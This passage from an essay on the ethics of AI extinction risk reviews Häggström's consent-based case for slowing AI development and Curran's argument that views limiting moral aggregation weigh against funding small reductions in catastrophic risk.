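Häggström, who criticized Bostrom for not mentioning consent, develops the point in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), which avoids putting a value on extinction. He describes a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5.

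The cases differ in three ways. Nobody knows the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, the stakes with AI are vastly higher on both sides, and only the taxi driver asks. Häggström thinks all three differences mean that Altman should be *more* careful than the driver. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He also calls longtermism "an impractical detour", because he thinks an AI that might kill us all by 2030 is reason enough to act.

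Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would rule out almost any large project. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything less than a veto isn't informed consent. Häggström instead asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Under this standard, a society can vote to accept the dangers of technologies such as cars or nuclear power. The standard also exempts trivial risks, such as a chance of one in 10^30.

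The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't state his own limit, but he thinks the current risk is well above it, in double digits. He warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

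The consent argument has an advantage over both calculations as a case for slowing AI, because they support a delay only if it lowers the risk enough. Like the taxi driver, a company that needs permission must wait for it even if waiting makes AI no safer.

However, an election leaves open whose consent is needed. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so their votes can't give consent for everyone else, and many people live in countries without free elections. A majority could also vote to go ahead despite a 10% risk, which would leave the minority facing a danger they hadn't accepted, much as before. And if one country stops while another continues, the citizens of the country that stopped still face a danger they never accepted. The consent argument is strongest against companies that go ahead on their own authority. A government deciding how long a pause should last still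 needs estimates of what the pause would achieve.

### What if small risks don't add up?

The present-people and future-value arguments both rely on adding up tiny benefits to huge numbers of people. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) examines moral views that restrict this kind of addition. These views are attractive because of cases where, for example, a bystander can stop a driverless train before it kills an unconscious man, but doing so will make the passengers late. It seems wrong to let him die, however many passengers there are.

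Curran then describes a philanthropist named Arthur, who can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people, which would halve a one-in-a-million risk that AI kills them all. The research saves 50 lives in expectation:

100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50

She argues that views restricting aggregation favor the ten patients, whether those views judge Arthur's choice by each person's prospects or by what is likely to happen.

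If we judge by people's prospects, each patient goes from certain death to almost certain survival, while each citizen's chance of survival rises by one in two million. The patients therefore have much stronger claims when we compare people one at a time. Some views allow smaller claims to add up if they are serious enough, so saving ten people from paralysis can outweigh saving one from death. To show that tiny risks aren't serious enough, Curran imagines a man who would have to cross a slightly dangerous road to help a choking child. The tiny risk to himself wouldn't justify refusing.

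The research would have a better likely outcome if each citizen's risk were independent, because about 50 people would then survive thanks to Arthur. But an AI catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so there is a 99.99995% chance that his money saves nobody. He therefore can't tell the ten patients that he is letting them die because he will probably save 50 others.

Everyone in this example is alive today, so the problem isn't limited to longtermism. The problem also remains if Beard and Kaczmarek are right about possible people, because Curran assumes that future people have full claims and still finds each claim extremely weak.

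How much this weakens the present-people argument depends on what the money would otherwise do. It is a serious problem for a donor choosing between AI safety and bednets, because malaria deaths are largely independent of one another, so a big enough donation to bednets will almost certainly save someone. It is less serious for Shulman and Thornley's government package, which on their figures gives each American a reduction in risk worth more than it costs. If the money comes from ordinary taxpayers and not from other life-saving programs, nobody loses anything comparable to a life, and the package can be justified even when we compare people one at a time.

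The same views could count against pausing AI development. Someone who will die this year without a cure that only AI could provide has a stronger individual complaint against a pause than anyone whose risk the pause would lower by one percentage point has against continuing development.

One objection is that real risks are often much higher than one in a million. Curran replies that the relevant number is how much a project *changes* the risk, which is usually very little. This is a good answer for a single donation, but a weaker one for a large joint effort that might cut a 10% risk in half, because that would lower each person's risk by five percentage points.

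Another reply is to first decide which harms are serious enough to count, and only then discount them for being unlikely. Death by AI would then count alongside the patients' deaths, and the total could favor the research. But Curran points out that the same rule would forbid a new flight path that created any chance, however small, of a plane falling on the one inhabitant of a remote island, even if it saved many passengers time.

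She accepts that her argument may count against the views she examines, since they also seem to rule out many ordinary precautions against natural disasters. She still thinks a plausible moral theory should require saving the man on the track and at least permit work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.
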